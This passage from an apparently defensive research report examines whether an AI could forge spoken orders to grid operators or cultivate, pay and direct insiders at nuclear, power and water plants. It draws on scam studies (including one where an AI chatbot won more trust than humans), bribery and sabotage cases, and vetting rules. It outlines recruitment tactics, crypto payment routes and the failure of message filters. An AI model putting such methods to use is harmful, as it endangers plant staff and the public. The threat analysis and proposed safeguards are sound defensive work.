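Electricity operators have a formal procedure for spoken instructions, but it is meant to prevent misunderstandings rather than detect forged orders. *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols*, a standard from NERC, which sets reliability rules for the North American grid, covers control rooms, local distributors and power stations. An operator who receives a spoken instruction from one other person must repeat it or ask to hear it again. If the operator repeats it correctly, the person who gave it confirms this. The US energy regulator, FERC, approved the standard in 2015.

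Repeating the instruction back confirms that the operator heard it correctly, but not who gave it. An impostor can listen to the repetition and say "correct" as easily as a real controller can, and can repeat the order if the operator asks to hear it again. The standard does not require either person to prove their identity, so an operator could obey a forged order while following the procedure exactly.

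Repeating an odd instruction aloud may still help a little, because it gives the operator, and anyone else in the room, another chance to notice that it makes no sense. Companies must also specify the names to use for connections between their systems. A careless forger might get those names wrong, though an AI that had obtained a company's documents probably wouldn't.

Some utilities add a separate rule about identity. Snohomish PUD's *Communications*, from the switching manual of a public utility in Washington State, tells staff to identify themselves and make sure they know whom they are talking to. A familiar voice was once reasonable evidence of identity, but voice cloning makes that evidence much weaker. The rule needs to include a way to verify identity, such as a call-back or a code.

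### Call-backs, codes and the right to wait

The FBI advises people to find a caller's number independently and ring it. At a power station, operators could keep a list of numbers for every control room that may give them orders. The caller must not choose the number or suggest whom to ask. In the alleged fraud against US companies, the employee who rang the lawyer may well have thought he was checking the story.

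Call-backs are slow, and the right person may not answer. Checking a code takes a few seconds, but someone has to distribute the codes, replace them and keep them secret. Anyone listening to an open line can learn a password that staff say aloud, so codes for important orders should work only once. Staff will also sometimes lose or misread a code, and may then reject a genuine order.

When NERC consulted the industry on a draft of its standard in 2013, one respondent warned that having to repeat an order back in an emergency could make an already fragile situation worse. Identity checks would add to the delay caused by repeating orders.

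Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how common forged orders are. If p is the share of orders that are forged, H the harm from obeying one, and D the cost of delaying a genuine order, a check that catches every forgery pays for itself roughly when:

p > D / H

If a forged order would do 10,000 times as much harm as a two-minute delay, calling back makes sense when more than one order in 10,000 is forged. A code that takes 12 seconds would make sense above one in 100,000, assuming that the harm from a delay is proportional to its length. For routine switching, a company that has never received a forged order might reasonably decide against calling back every time.

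A better rule would depend on the action ordered. Orders that are hard to undo and seldom urgent, such as changing a safety setting, should always require a code and a call-back. If the action is urgent and makes the plant safer, the operator could obey first and check immediately after. This exception needs a limit, because a forger who told many power stations to shut down "for safety" at once could cause a blackout. A second shutdown order within the hour could require a code.

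Operators also need a clear right to wait until they have checked an order. This is a smaller concession for an organisation than the right Hering seemed to want, because the operator judges only whether the order is authentic. The right would have to protect people who delay a genuine order in good faith. Hofling's nurses had a rule that gave them grounds to refuse, but they still obeyed because refusing would have made their working lives difficult. Senior managers could make waiting easier by accepting the same checks, even when they are in a hurry.

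### Testing pairs with false orders

NERC already requires grid control centres to assess at least once a year how well their staff follow the communication rules. Companies could add unannounced false orders to those assessments, in a simulator or on safely disconnected equipment. Some calls would use a cloned voice and no code, and others would be genuine orders with a correct code. A few genuine orders should carry a mistyped code, to measure how often and for how long the check delays real instructions.

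Researchers would randomly assign operators to work alone or in pairs, and to use either a call-back rule or the company's existing procedure. Before talking to each other, both people in some pairs would write down whether they believed the order was genuine. Comparing those notes with what the pair then did would show whether discussion exposes forgeries or spreads one person's mistake to the other.

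If half of the pairs obeyed a forged order under the existing procedure and 30 percent did so with call-backs, researchers would need about 93 pairs in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, so several companies would probably have to take part. A supervisor should be ready to stop each test before anyone touches live equipment, as Hofling's observers stopped the nurses. The supervisor should also call off the test if a real emergency begins.

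## Whether insiders can be cultivated and paid from a distance

Someone who wants to recruit a missile technician or plant operator over the internet has to win that person's trust and keep it for weeks, usually without meeting, whereas a forged order has to convince people for only a few minutes. Romance scammers gain and keep strangers' trust this way every day, so romance scams provide the largest body of evidence on whether it can work.

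### Trust in people the victim has never met

A romance scammer poses as a lover and asks for money. In "pig-butchering", which some researchers call romance-baiting because the older name demeans the victims, a long and friendly courtship leads to a fake investment. The FBI's centre for internet crime complaints (IC3, 2026) counted 23,159 complaints about romance scams in 2025, with losses of $929 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. It counted 72,984 complaints about investment fraud, with losses of $8.6 billion, or about $118,000 per complaint. Cryptocurrency investment scams, the kind pig-butchering usually leads to, cost Americans $7.2 billion, according to Gizmodo's *Crypto Investment Scams Were the Most Costly Type of Fraud* (2026).

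Investment frauds that begin with a courtship seem to cause losses as large as those that don't. Acharya and Holz (2024), in *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams*, found about 3,550 cases in complaints, social media posts and news reports. The victims had lost more than $521 million, or roughly $147,000 each, an amount few people would send to someone they didn't trust.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them low-level workers whom traffickers had forced into the job. They described three stages. Workers first contact many people and pick out the promising ones, then spend weeks or months building trust. Finally, senior staff take over and draw the victim into a fake investment.

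Workers drop people who have little money, seldom reply or stay suspicious, and keep those who seem lonely, responsive and trusting. Older people lose the most. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $7.7 billion to internet crime of all kinds in 2025, compared with $4.6 billion for people in their 30s and 40s, according to AARP's *New FBI Report* (2026). Older people may lose more partly because they have more savings.

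A recruiter who needs someone in a critical post has far fewer people to choose from than a scammer does. If one person in a thousand gives in, a scammer who contacts a million people gets about a thousand victims, but a recruiter who needs someone from a unit of 40 has only about a 4 percent chance of getting even one. The loss figures show that strangers can win deep trust online, but not how often they succeed, because nobody counts the people who ignored the first message.

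### A week of messages from an AI

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI could build trust. Twenty-two volunteers, mostly from a university community, spent at least 15 minutes a day for seven days messaging each of two partners on WhatsApp. One partner was a person with six hours of training. The other, unknown to the volunteers, was an AI built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both followed a plan based on real scams, but the researchers kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

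The volunteers trusted the AI more than the human, on an average of three standard questionnaires (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust, but could have been due to chance for how reliable the partner seemed. Forty-six percent of the volunteers installed the AI's app, compared with 18 percent who installed the human's. They sent the AI 70 to 80 percent of their messages, and one called its company "almost addictive".

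The AI achieved this while texting like a person, in short messages with delays of up to several minutes. In the debate experiments, an AI limited to human length and speed lost its lead over coached champions. Speed may matter less for winning affection than for winning an argument. But the human partners here were not experts like the debate champions. They did the task as part of their ordinary jobs, without the months of practice a real scam worker has.

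The app result is weaker than the trust result. About ten people complied with the AI's request and four with the human's, and by a standard test that difference would be statistically significant only if all four had also complied with the AI's. The AI's app was also a productivity tool, while the human's was a puzzle game. The volunteers had agreed to keep talking, whereas a real target can stop replying, and installing an app for a friend is a very small favor.

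Both models are now well behind the best available. A current system would probably make fewer mistakes, such as forgetting a volunteer's name, though the volunteers readily forgave these. Seven days is far shorter than a real courtship, which can last for months.

Scam companies already use AI for part of this work. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described an AI that ran the whole courtship. The main obstacle to this was that forced labour was still cheaper.

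### Offers to people with access

The case closest to the nuclear forces apparently involved no money. David Slater, a retired Army lieutenant colonel with a Top Secret clearance, worked as a civilian at US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces. Between February and April 2022 he passed secret information about the war in Ukraine to someone on a dating site. The person claimed to be a woman in Ukraine and called him her "secret informant love", according to the Department of Justice's *Air Force Employee Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy*.

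Brading's *Civilian sentenced 5 years following classified information leak* reports that a judge sentenced Slater to 70 months in prison and fined him $25,000. Neither account mentions a payment or explains how investigators discovered the leak. Slater had passed his vetting and knew that leaking was a crime, yet a stranger's attention was enough to get him to do it. But he could leak alone by typing a message, whereas a technician who works beside a partner would also have to deceive or recruit that partner.

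A much larger offer failed in 2020. Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian citizen, contacted an employee of Tesla's Nevada factory on WhatsApp. *The FBI broke up a Russian hacker plot to extort millions* (Pressman, 2020) reports that the two had met years earlier and that Kriuchkov travelled to Nevada to see the employee. After a few days of sightseeing, he asked the employee over dinner to put malicious software on Tesla's network. The Department of Justice's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* (2020) puts the promised payment at $1 million, while SecurityWeek's *Russian to be Deported After Failed Tesla Ransomware Plot* puts it at $500,000.

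The employee told Tesla, which called the FBI, according to the Department of Justice. Agents listened in on further meetings and arrested Kriuchkov as he tried to leave the country. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to time served. An AI could not have taken the employee to dinner, but it also would not have faced arrest.

Smaller bribes worked at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. Coinbase (2025) disclosed that criminals had used cash offers to get a small group of overseas support agents to copy customer data. *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) describes a lawsuit alleging that the insiders earned $200 for each photo of a customer's account. They worked in India for TaskUs, an outsourcing company. According to the lawsuit, two of them recruited colleagues, and some managers joined in.

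TaskUs fired 226 people at the site in January 2025, about four months after the lawsuit says the thefts began, but maintains that only two employees stole data. Coinbase told regulators about the breach in May, after it received an email demanding payment, according to CryptoSlate's *Coinbase claims arrest in the $355 million insider extortion scheme*. The theft affected 69,461 people. Coinbase refused to pay the $20 million ransom and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to arrests and convictions.

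If the lawsuit is right, the outsiders had to win over only one or two employees, who then spread the offer among people who trusted them. This would be a simple case of correlated compromise in a workforce that handled sensitive data every day. None of these accounts describes a support agent reporting an offer.

### Saboteurs hired by message

In May 2025 Roman Lavrynovych, a 21-year-old Ukrainian in London, set fire to a car and the entrances of two houses, all connected with the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer. The Central Criminal Court's *Sentencing Remarks* (2026) describe how he took instructions from a contact called "EL", whom he had never met and whose motives he didn't ask about. He had done small paid jobs for EL before. He received nothing for the car because he had filmed too little of the fire, but he still agreed to set fire to the houses.

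EL had offered him £3,000 in cryptocurrency, according to Newswav's *Two stooges for Russian-speaking taskmaster guilty of arson attack*. The judge found that he was too poor to eat properly, wanted money for his father's medical treatment and was somewhat vulnerable because of low intellectual ability. He was jailed for seven years, and a friend who was never promised more than £100 was jailed for two years.

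The Metropolitan Police's *Two men sentenced for conspiracy to commit arson* explains that detectives traced Lavrynovych through CCTV and then recovered his messages. Police said that nothing indicated EL worked for a state. The friend had brought in another man to help with the car without telling him what the job was, and that man ran off when he realised.

Governments hire people in much the same way. *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), from ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, counts 151 incidents in Europe linked to Russia between February 2022 and February 2026. About 95 percent of the 172 known perpetrators had no formal link to Russian intelligence, and money was the most important motive. Many began with simple tasks for very small sums before the tasks and payments grew. People who travelled to another country for an attack usually received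 a few hundred euros, while committed supporters of the Kremlin often received several thousand.

A German security official told reporters for OCCRP's *'Make a Molotov Cocktail'* that such recruits often don't know whether they are working for a secret service or for organised crime. People who take work without knowing this would probably not ask whether their employer is an AI.

ICCT's figures cover only incidents that investigators could attribute to Russia. Germany alone recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, and police rarely identify the culprits. The recruits also were not insiders in the usual sense, since none of ICCT's categories (youngsters, settled migrants, criminals and extremists, believers, and travellers) is defined by a job at the target. About a quarter had criminal records, which would count against them under the PRP.

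Criminals also advertise openly for insiders. *Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a report by the security company Intel 471 on 85 records from criminal forums, messaging services and other marketplaces. Forty-five concerned recruitment, and these most often mentioned the transport, technology and telecommunications industries. Some recruiters offered payment per task or a share of the proceeds, and some paid brokers to find suitable staff.

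Intel 471 sells this kind of intelligence, and its sample depends on where it looked. Anyone can also falsely post that they have an insider. The records show that a market exists and that an AI could hire a broker instead of finding employees itself, but not how many recruiters succeeded.

### From losing money to breaking a duty

Most scam victims believe they are investing wisely or helping someone they love. They risk their own money and see nothing wrong in what they do. A launch officer or plant operator would have to betray colleagues and risk prison, so scammers' success rates would probably overstate how often a recruiter would succeed.

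Small, innocent-looking requests can narrow that gap. Each is only slightly worse than the last, and someone who has already broken a minor rule must admit it to report the next request. The European cases fit this pattern, but they come only from people who kept going, because those who quit after one odd job never appeared in court.

The defenders' worked example assumes a single open offer, which 5 percent of people accept and 30 percent report. Suppose instead that a recruiter makes five requests that gradually become more serious, and that 10 percent of people stop replying at each one. As before, he needs two recruits before the first report. The table shows how the result depends on the share who report him at each request.

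| Report at each request | Go along with all five | Report at some point | Recruiter gets two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 50% | 12% | 66% |
| 10% | 33% | 34% | 24% |
| 30% | 8% | 69% | 1% |

These shares are assumptions, and in practice the last request would alarm people more than the first. But the calculation suggests that training staff to recognise a bribe isn't enough. If they don't report the small favours that come before it, a patient recruiter could have a far better chance than the 2 percent in the defenders' example. But if they report small favours as readily as open bribes, a gradual approach is riskier for him, because every extra request gives someone another chance to report him.

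### Whether an AI could pay

An AI would not need much money to make offers like these. The average loss in a romance-scam complaint would cover about ten offers of £3,000, and nine average investment-fraud losses would cover a $1 million bribe. Even at nuclear sites, people have acted for small gains. Camp and Williams describe Leonid Smirnov, who took highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant because he wanted a new stove and refrigerator.

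AI already helps criminals get money. The FBI received 22,364 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* (2026). Those figures cover any fraud that involved AI, and presumably people ran most of the schemes and kept the proceeds. There seems to be no public case of an AI that raised money on its own and used it to pay an insider.

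Scam insiders interviewed by Gressel and colleagues said that senior staff handle the final stage themselves, including the fake platforms and the laundering, because a mistake could waste weeks of work. That risk gives criminals with skilled staff a reason to be cautious, but it doesn't show that an AI would fail at that stage.

Moving the money may be easier than raising it. A cryptocurrency wallet needs only a secret key, so software can control one without a bank account. Turning the coins into cash usually requires an identity check, but the recruit or an accomplice can do that. Lavrynovych's friend was supposed to collect the payment for him. A person or government using an AI as a recruiter could also give it a budget.

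For a single act of sabotage, the AI might not need any money. Kriuchkov promised to pay only after the software was in place, and EL got a car burned without paying. An experienced insider would probably want some money in advance. Some of the deals Intel 471 found used staged payments or escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the work is done.

A payment gives outsiders a chance to notice the plot before the act, because banks and exchanges routinely check transactions. That chance may be small. *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, says that recruiters often pay low-level saboteurs in cryptocurrency, which makes the source of the money hard to trace (Fosse 107, *How Russia is using disposable agents from Ukraine to sabotage Europe*). Other payments went through the bank accounts of people with no obvious criminal profile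 (AML Intelligence, 2026). Still, HSToday reports that since 2024 the FBI has warned more than 8,000 people that they were victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, so investigators can find some schemes while they are running.

Persuasion leaves a fuller record, but usually nobody reads it in time. In the Starmer case, detectives had thousands of messages, but only after the fires. Automated filters may not help much. Gressel and colleagues ran three on 250 AI-written courtship conversations, and none detected a scam. The few conversations flagged were false alarms, such as a friendly joke that one filter misclassified as harassment. A filter that assessed whole conversations instead of single messages might do better.

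An AI that relied on affection or empty promises would therefore avoid the checks most likely to expose it early.

### What would show how often people report

Of the cases involving Slater, Tesla, Coinbase and Lavrynovych, only Tesla's is known to have come to light because the person approached reported it. These cases can't show how often people report such approaches, because an attempt that an employee quietly refuses never becomes public, and employers may not publicise the reports they receive.

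Scam reports offer a rough comparison for how often staff would report a recruiter. *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (beSpacific, 2026) cites a Consumer Federation of America estimate that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, more than seven times what they reported to the FBI. By that estimate, about 14 percent of losses were reported. If 14 percent of approached staff reported a recruiter and 5 percent accepted his offer, he would have about a 7 percent chance of getting two recruits before anyone reported him. But scam victims may keep quiet out of shame, and nuclear staff have a duty to report, so the reporting rate among nuclear staff could be very different.

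Recruiters' records would be better evidence. When police seize a recruiter's phone or account, they could count the employees he contacted and ask their employers how many had told security. That would show how often people accept or report real approaches, and it would include those who stopped replying. Investigators should separately analyse recruiters who were caught because someone reported them, since those cases would make reporting look more common than it is.

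Employers could also survey certified staff confidentially, asking whether a stranger had sought information or favours from them in the past year and whether they had told anyone. If 2 percent of 10,000 staff had been approached and 30 percent of those had reported it, their 200 answers would be enough to estimate the reporting rate to within about six percentage points. A survey would miss people who still think of the recruiter as a friend.

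The proposed trial of AI and human recruiters could cover those people if the testers made a series of small requests and recorded which one each person first reported. If about 30 percent of the remaining staff reported at each step, the defenders' case would stay strong even against a patient recruiter, but if only 3 percent did, a second person would offer much less protection than the defenders expect.

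## What insiders have done at power, water and industrial plants

Employees have damaged equipment at power stations, water plants and factories for at least fifty years, and courts, regulators and journalists have described some of the cases. None is known to have involved an AI. The cases give some idea of who commits sabotage, why, and whether a second person could have stopped it.

### Counts from American nuclear plants

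The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator of civil nuclear plants, counted 32 possibly deliberate damaging acts at 24 reactors and reactor construction sites from 1974 to 1980. The NRC attributed most of them to insiders, according to Bunn and Sagan. Some may have been mistakes, since a valve can be left in the wrong position deliberately or by accident.

GAO's *Additional Improvements Needed In Physical Security At Nuclear Powerplants* (1983), a review by Congress's audit office, reports that the NRC listed 510 security events at nuclear plants between 1976 and June 1982. Of these, 346 were bomb threats, only three of which involved an actual device. The NRC also identified eleven possibly deliberate acts against equipment in the plants' most sensitive areas from 1980 to 1982. Employees had apparently committed all eleven, four of them at one plant during a labour dispute.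 The NRC considered only one of the eleven serious enough to report to Congress, and no sabotage had ever caused a dangerous release of radiation.

Some of the targets were safety systems that a plant uses only in an emergency, so damage could go unnoticed until then. NRC's *Operational Response to Events Concerning Deliberate Acts Directed Against Plant Equipment* (1983) describes a plant where an operator on a night-time tour found that someone had disabled part of the emergency cooling system, which staff had checked about eight and a half hours earlier. Nobody proved a motive. At another plant, where someone had apparently caused a pump to shut down, the company suspected a labour dispute.

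*Nuclear plant security*, a trade-journal article, describes the likely saboteur as a disgruntled or vengeful employee with less than two years' service who acts on impulse. It adds that companies shouldn't trust long-serving staff without question.

The NRC's own staff were less worried, concluding in 1989 that insider sabotage had not been a significant problem in the United States, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Design for the Reduction of Vulnerability to Industrial Sabotage*. They had considered giving 71 new plants an extra, heavily protected cooling system, at a total cost of about $725 million, but did not require it. Their conclusion is reasonable as a judgement about harm to the public, but it doesn't mean that employees rarely tried to damage anything.

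### Surry and Koeberg

On May 7, 1979, staff inspecting new fuel at the Surry nuclear station in Virginia found that someone had tampered with the covers on 62 of 64 fuel assemblies and poured a chemical over the fuel. The fuel was in a locked, alarmed building that staff entered with coded cards, according to the NRC's *Attempted Damage to New Fuel Assemblies* (1979). A Reuters report from the time, *F.B.I. suspects attempt to sabotage N-plant*, said there was little or no damage and cleaning would take about two weeks.

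About a month later, two employees training as reactor operators held a press conference and said they had done it to expose safety problems. The NRC refuted most of their claims, according to The Texas Observer (1981).

A jury convicted both men in October and set the minimum sentence of two years in prison. The judge had already thrown out several other charges, including conspiracy and breaking and entering. NRC's *Information Notice No. 79-12A, Attempted Damage to New Fuel Assemblies* (1979) explains that those charges were dismissed mainly because the company had authorised both men to enter sensitive areas unescorted. A two-person rule might not have stopped them, since each could have served as the other's second person.

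A bombing in December 1982 did far more damage at Koeberg, South Africa's nuclear power station. The bomber, Rodney Wilkinson, was a draftsman for one of the contractors building the plant. Van Wyk (2015), in *Nuclear terrorism in Africa*, writes that nobody had checked his background. A check would have shown that he opposed nuclear power and had deserted from the army.

After about 18 months on the site, Wilkinson stole a set of building plans. He and his girlfriend, Heather Gray, took them to Zimbabwe and offered them to the African National Congress (ANC), the banned movement fighting white minority rule. The ANC feared a trap by the security services, so it vetted him before asking him to carry out an attack. He then went back to work at Koeberg and travelled to Swaziland once a month for guidance from an ANC commander.

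Koeberg's managers had tightened security that year after outsiders twice got into the security zone, but Wilkinson still smuggled in four bombs. He timed them for a weekend, when the site would be deserted. The plant had not yet started up, so the explosions released no radiation. Repairs cost almost 500 million rand, and the attack delayed the plant by 18 months.

A newspaper first publicly named the bomber in 1995. The Truth Commission's *Decision* (1999) granted him amnesty because the attack was politically motivated. It describes him as acting on orders, which is true of the bombing, but he had approached the ANC first.

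### Two cases without a known culprit

In late October 2012, staff at the San Onofre nuclear plant in California found engine coolant in the oil of a backup generator. The generator was down for maintenance and both reactors had been offline since January, so there was no immediate danger. The plant's operator told regulators it had found evidence of possible tampering, but a spokeswoman said the evidence was not conclusive, according to KPBS's *Possible Tampering Found At San Onofre* (2012).

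Utility Dive reported that the company was looking into whether a disgruntled employee was responsible. Contract talks had been bitter and morale was low. *Sabotage Suspected at San Onofre Nuclear Power Plant* (Raftery, 2012) reports that the FBI said it was reviewing the incident. No public charges seem to have followed.

Such suspicion can fall on many people. After an earlier suspected case at San Onofre, investigators found that 13 people had access to the area, according to the NRC's *Possible Tampering Events* (1988). Good access rules also don't necessarily prevent tampering. In 1996, staff at the Crystal River plant in Florida found a penny inside an oil strainer, and the NRC treated it as possible tampering even though the plant was following its screening and access rules.

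The damage at Doel 4, a Belgian reactor, was much greater. On August 5, 2014, about 65,000 litres of lubricating oil drained from its turbine system in 37 minutes, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*. The plant shut down automatically, but the turbine had run without lubrication and was badly damaged. The Belgian broadcaster BRF put the cost of repairs and lost production at just under €140 million.

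Belgian regulators thought a worker had probably damaged the turbine at the Doel 4 nuclear plant deliberately, according to World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014). The operator said no outsider had entered the plant, as reported in Power Engineering's *Electrabel confirms Doel 4 nuclear power plant sabotage* (2014). VRT NWS reported that investigators were focusing on terrorism, and a Belgian official believed someone had planned the act for a long time. World Nuclear News' *'Significant damage' to Doel 4 turbine* reports that the incident did not affect the safety of workers or the public.

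Investigators still had not found the culprit when the operator announced that the reactor would restart in December, according to The Brussels Times' *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations*. At both San Onofre and Doel, staff noticed the damage long before anyone could say who had caused it. A second person in the room might have prevented the act and would at least have witnessed it.

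### Water plants and former staff

In three well-known water cases, the suspect had already left the job. Vitek Boden had worked for a contractor that installed radio-controlled sewage equipment for Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia. After he left, the local council turned him down for a job. For about two months in early 2000, he interfered with the sewage system by radio, and roughly 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled into parks and waterways. Engineers first looked for technical faults. Police caught him that April, and a court sentenced him to two years in prison in 2001.

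Wyatt Travnichek resigned from a rural water district in Kansas in January 2019. About two months later he logged in remotely and shut down the district's treatment plant. He told investigators that he had been drunk and remembered nothing. He pleaded guilty in 2021, but his motive remains unclear.

Rambler Gallo worked for a company that ran the water treatment plant in Discovery Bay, California, which serves about 15,000 people. In 2023, US prosecutors charged him with remotely removing important software from the plant's computers in January 2021, after he resigned.

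None of these men still had permission to use the systems, so strictly speaking none was still an insider. By then, screening and observation by colleagues would have helped little. Closing their accounts promptly would have been cheaper than adding a second operator and more likely to work, at least in the two American cases.

### A factory engineer and a paid informant

In 2023 an engineer at Messer North America, an industrial gas company, locked administrators out of its computer network and demanded 20 bitcoin, then worth about $750,000. He had planned to target thousands of computers, according to *Messer North America engineer sentenced for New Jersey network sabotage* (Topping, 2026). He received 32 months in prison, and *Insider Cyber Extortion Plot Against Industrial Firm Lands Engineer in Prison* (Townsend, 2026) describes the case as insider extortion. He apparently acted alone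 and sought payment from the company, so he needed no outside recruiter.

A Ukrainian case from October 2026 did involve a recruiter. A court in Zaporizhzhia sentenced a 45-year-old man to 15 years in prison for treason and an explosives offence. In 2025 he had agreed to work for Russia's security service, the FSB, which reached him through an acquaintance in occupied territory. Among other paid tasks, he sent his handler pictures and the location of an electricity substation that supplied a city's water pumps, and told the handler that a strike there could cut off the water. InternetUA's *У Запоріжжі винесли вирок ворожому агенту, який хотів залишити без води місто* (2026), the source for this account, does not describe him as an employee of the substation or the waterworks. He could help an attack on both without entering either site, working around a second person or passing a background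 check.

### Who acted, and what a second person could have done

The table leaves out the Ukrainian informant because he does not appear to have been an insider. Its last column assumes an honest partner who is present and understands the work.

| Case | Role | Access | Apparent motive | Acted | Would a partner have blocked it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surry, 1979 | Two trainee operators | Valid | Expose safety problems | Together | Only a third person |
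| Koeberg, 1982 | Contractor's draftsman | Valid | Political | With his girlfriend and the ANC | Probably |
| Maroochy, 2000 | Contractor's former employee | Ended | Probably a grievance | Alone | No |
| San Onofre, 2012 | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly a labour dispute | Unknown | Probably |
| Doel 4, 2014 | Probably a worker | Probably valid | Unknown | Unknown | Probably |
| Kansas, 2019 | Former employee | Ended | Unclear | Alone | No |
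| California, 2021 (alleged) | Contractor's former employee | Ended | Unclear | Alone | No |
| Messer, 2023 | Network engineer | Apparently valid | Money | Apparently alone | Only if commands needed two approvals |

Six of the eight cases have a known culprit or suspect. In four of those six, one person apparently acted alone, and in three the person had already left the job. No outsider is known to have made the first approach in any of the six. Wilkinson came closest to being a recruit, but he volunteered, as most of the spies in Camp and Williams's study did.

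Ordinary two-person control, which most of these sites did not apply, would probably have blocked three of the eight acts. Its effectiveness depends heavily on how the saboteur reached the equipment. In the three water cases and at Messer, the person used a radio or a computer network, so a partner standing beside the machinery would have made no difference.

At plants with remote access, an AI might need only a working password rather than a recruit on site. *Framework to Understand Insider Threats to Power Grids* (GHale, 2026) describes a simulation in which attackers with inside help reached the most damaging stages of an attack in fewer steps than other attackers. Dividing the network into closely guarded parts cut one measure of exposure by about 69 percent, but no single safeguard greatly reduced every kind of risk. These results are based on assumptions about attackers rather than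 a count of real cases.

### Cases that never reach a list

These eight cases are not a fair sample. Companies have little reason to publicise sabotage by their own staff, and governments may keep serious cases secret. Bunn and Sagan point out that nuclear operators routinely share information about accidents through international organisations but have no comparable system for security incidents. A skilled saboteur might also make the damage look like a breakdown, so that nobody records it as sabotage. On the other hand, San Onofre and some of the NRC's 32 acts may have been accidents.

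The absence of recruits among the six cases with a known suspect is particularly weak evidence that recruits rarely commit such acts. Even if those cases were a random sample, the result would be consistent with recruits committing up to 39 percent of all such acts.

Recruited saboteurs may also be harder to catch. A man who has just quarrelled with his employer is an obvious suspect, and the Surry pair identified themselves. If recruits committed a quarter of all sabotage, and investigators solved 60 percent of ordinary cases but only 20 percent of those involving recruits, recruits would make up 10 percent of solved cases. The chance of finding none among six of them would be about 53 percent. The solving rates are guesses, but the example shows that recruits could be fairly common and still be missing from a list this short.

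### What an AI recruiter could use

Some of the people in these cases had a grievance or a cause before they acted. An AI that looked for such people could find many candidates at once in a bitter labour dispute.

An employee who damages a pump to embarrass a manager may still refuse to follow a stranger's instructions or help hurt the public. Bunn and Sagan believe that many of the nuclear incidents, including Koeberg and San Onofre, were meant to send a message, not to spread radioactivity. At Koeberg, Wilkinson chose a weekend before the plant had started up. The harm in most of these cases was therefore modest partly because the saboteurs wanted it to be. An AI that chose the target or misled an employee about the consequences could cause more harm than the employee intended.

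Koeberg is the best example of how an outside organisation can make a willing insider effective. An AI could have encouraged Wilkinson and helped him plan by message, though it would have had the same trouble as the ANC in telling a genuine volunteer from a police trap. It would also have needed other people to supply the explosives. The water cases and the Messer attack required no such supplies.

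In future cases, investigators could check whether the suspect had discussed the grievance with a chatbot or an online stranger, and who first suggested the sabotage. A suspect who believed he was talking to a sympathetic colleague might not think to mention the conversation. If police looked only for human accomplices, they could record an employee recruited by an AI as having acted alone.

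## Access and fitness-for-duty rules at nuclear plants and electric utilities

A contractor like Rodney Wilkinson, the Koeberg bomber, could not enter the inner areas of a working American reactor unescorted today until the operator had checked his identity, work history, debts and criminal record and a psychologist had assessed him. The rules for grid control rooms require much less vetting, and federal law does not require water companies to check their staff at all.

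### Getting through the gate

The current checks on reactor workers grew out of orders issued after September 11, 2001, which NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) turned into permanent rules. eCFR's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* gives the current text, section 73.56 of Title 10 of the federal regulations. The section applies to anyone who enters a plant's protected area, or the more sensitive "vital areas", without an escort. It also applies to anyone who could harm the plant's safety or security through a computer, whether on site or elsewhere.

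An applicant signs a consent form and discloses his personal history. The company confirms his identity and questions his employers from the past three years. It must contact every employer from the most recent year, but for each month of the two years before that, it needs to contact only the one he worked for longest. It also examines his full credit history, speaks to references outside his family and obtains his criminal record.

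A psychologist or psychiatrist then assesses the applicant with a standard test. The assessment includes an interview if the scores raise concerns or if the job is critical, such as reactor operator or armed guard. The applicant must also pass an exam on recognising worrying behaviour in colleagues. A reviewing official may grant access only after all these steps.

If one plant denies a person access, no other plant may let them in, even with an escort, until they have passed the whole process again. They can correct mistakes in their file and ask for an impartial internal review, but remain barred in the meantime.

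### What happens between checks

Most workers undergo new criminal and credit checks every five years. People in critical jobs, including operators, guards, security managers and network administrators, undergo these checks every three years and a new psychological assessment every five years. At least every 31 days, a manager must review the list of people allowed into each vital area and remove anyone who no longer needs access.

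Everyone with access takes refresher training about once a year and must report colleagues' behaviour that could threaten safety or security. Supervisors review each person annually and must interview those they seldom see. Workers must also report their own arrests and court cases promptly, and the reviewing official must consider each report the day it arrives.

Section 73.56 leaves a gap that a recruiter could exploit. It requires workers to report their own legal troubles and their colleagues' behaviour, but it doesn't explicitly require them to report a stranger who has offered them money or asked odd questions. Plants may well add that duty in their own procedures, and a separate NRC rule covers how companies report suspicious activity. Still, the defenders' case depends on people reporting such approaches, so the duty should be added to the rule that every worker has to follow, at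 almost no cost.

### Drugs, alcohol and fatigue

Part 26 of the same title sets the fitness-for-duty rules. Companies test people for drugs and alcohol before granting access, at random, when someone seems impaired, after certain accidents, and as follow-up to an earlier violation. A worker normally loses access for at least 14 days after a first positive result and for five years after a second. Anyone who tries to cheat the test loses access permanently.

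Part 26 also limits working hours for operators, guards and some maintenance staff, generally to 16 hours in any 24-hour period and 72 hours in any seven days. The limits are meant to prevent mistakes, but a tired operator is presumably also easier to deceive. NRC's *Fitness for Duty Programs* lists employee assistance programs among the required elements.

The NRC published these results for 2018 to 2020, the last year in draft. "Positive" includes refusals and samples that someone had tampered with.

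| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
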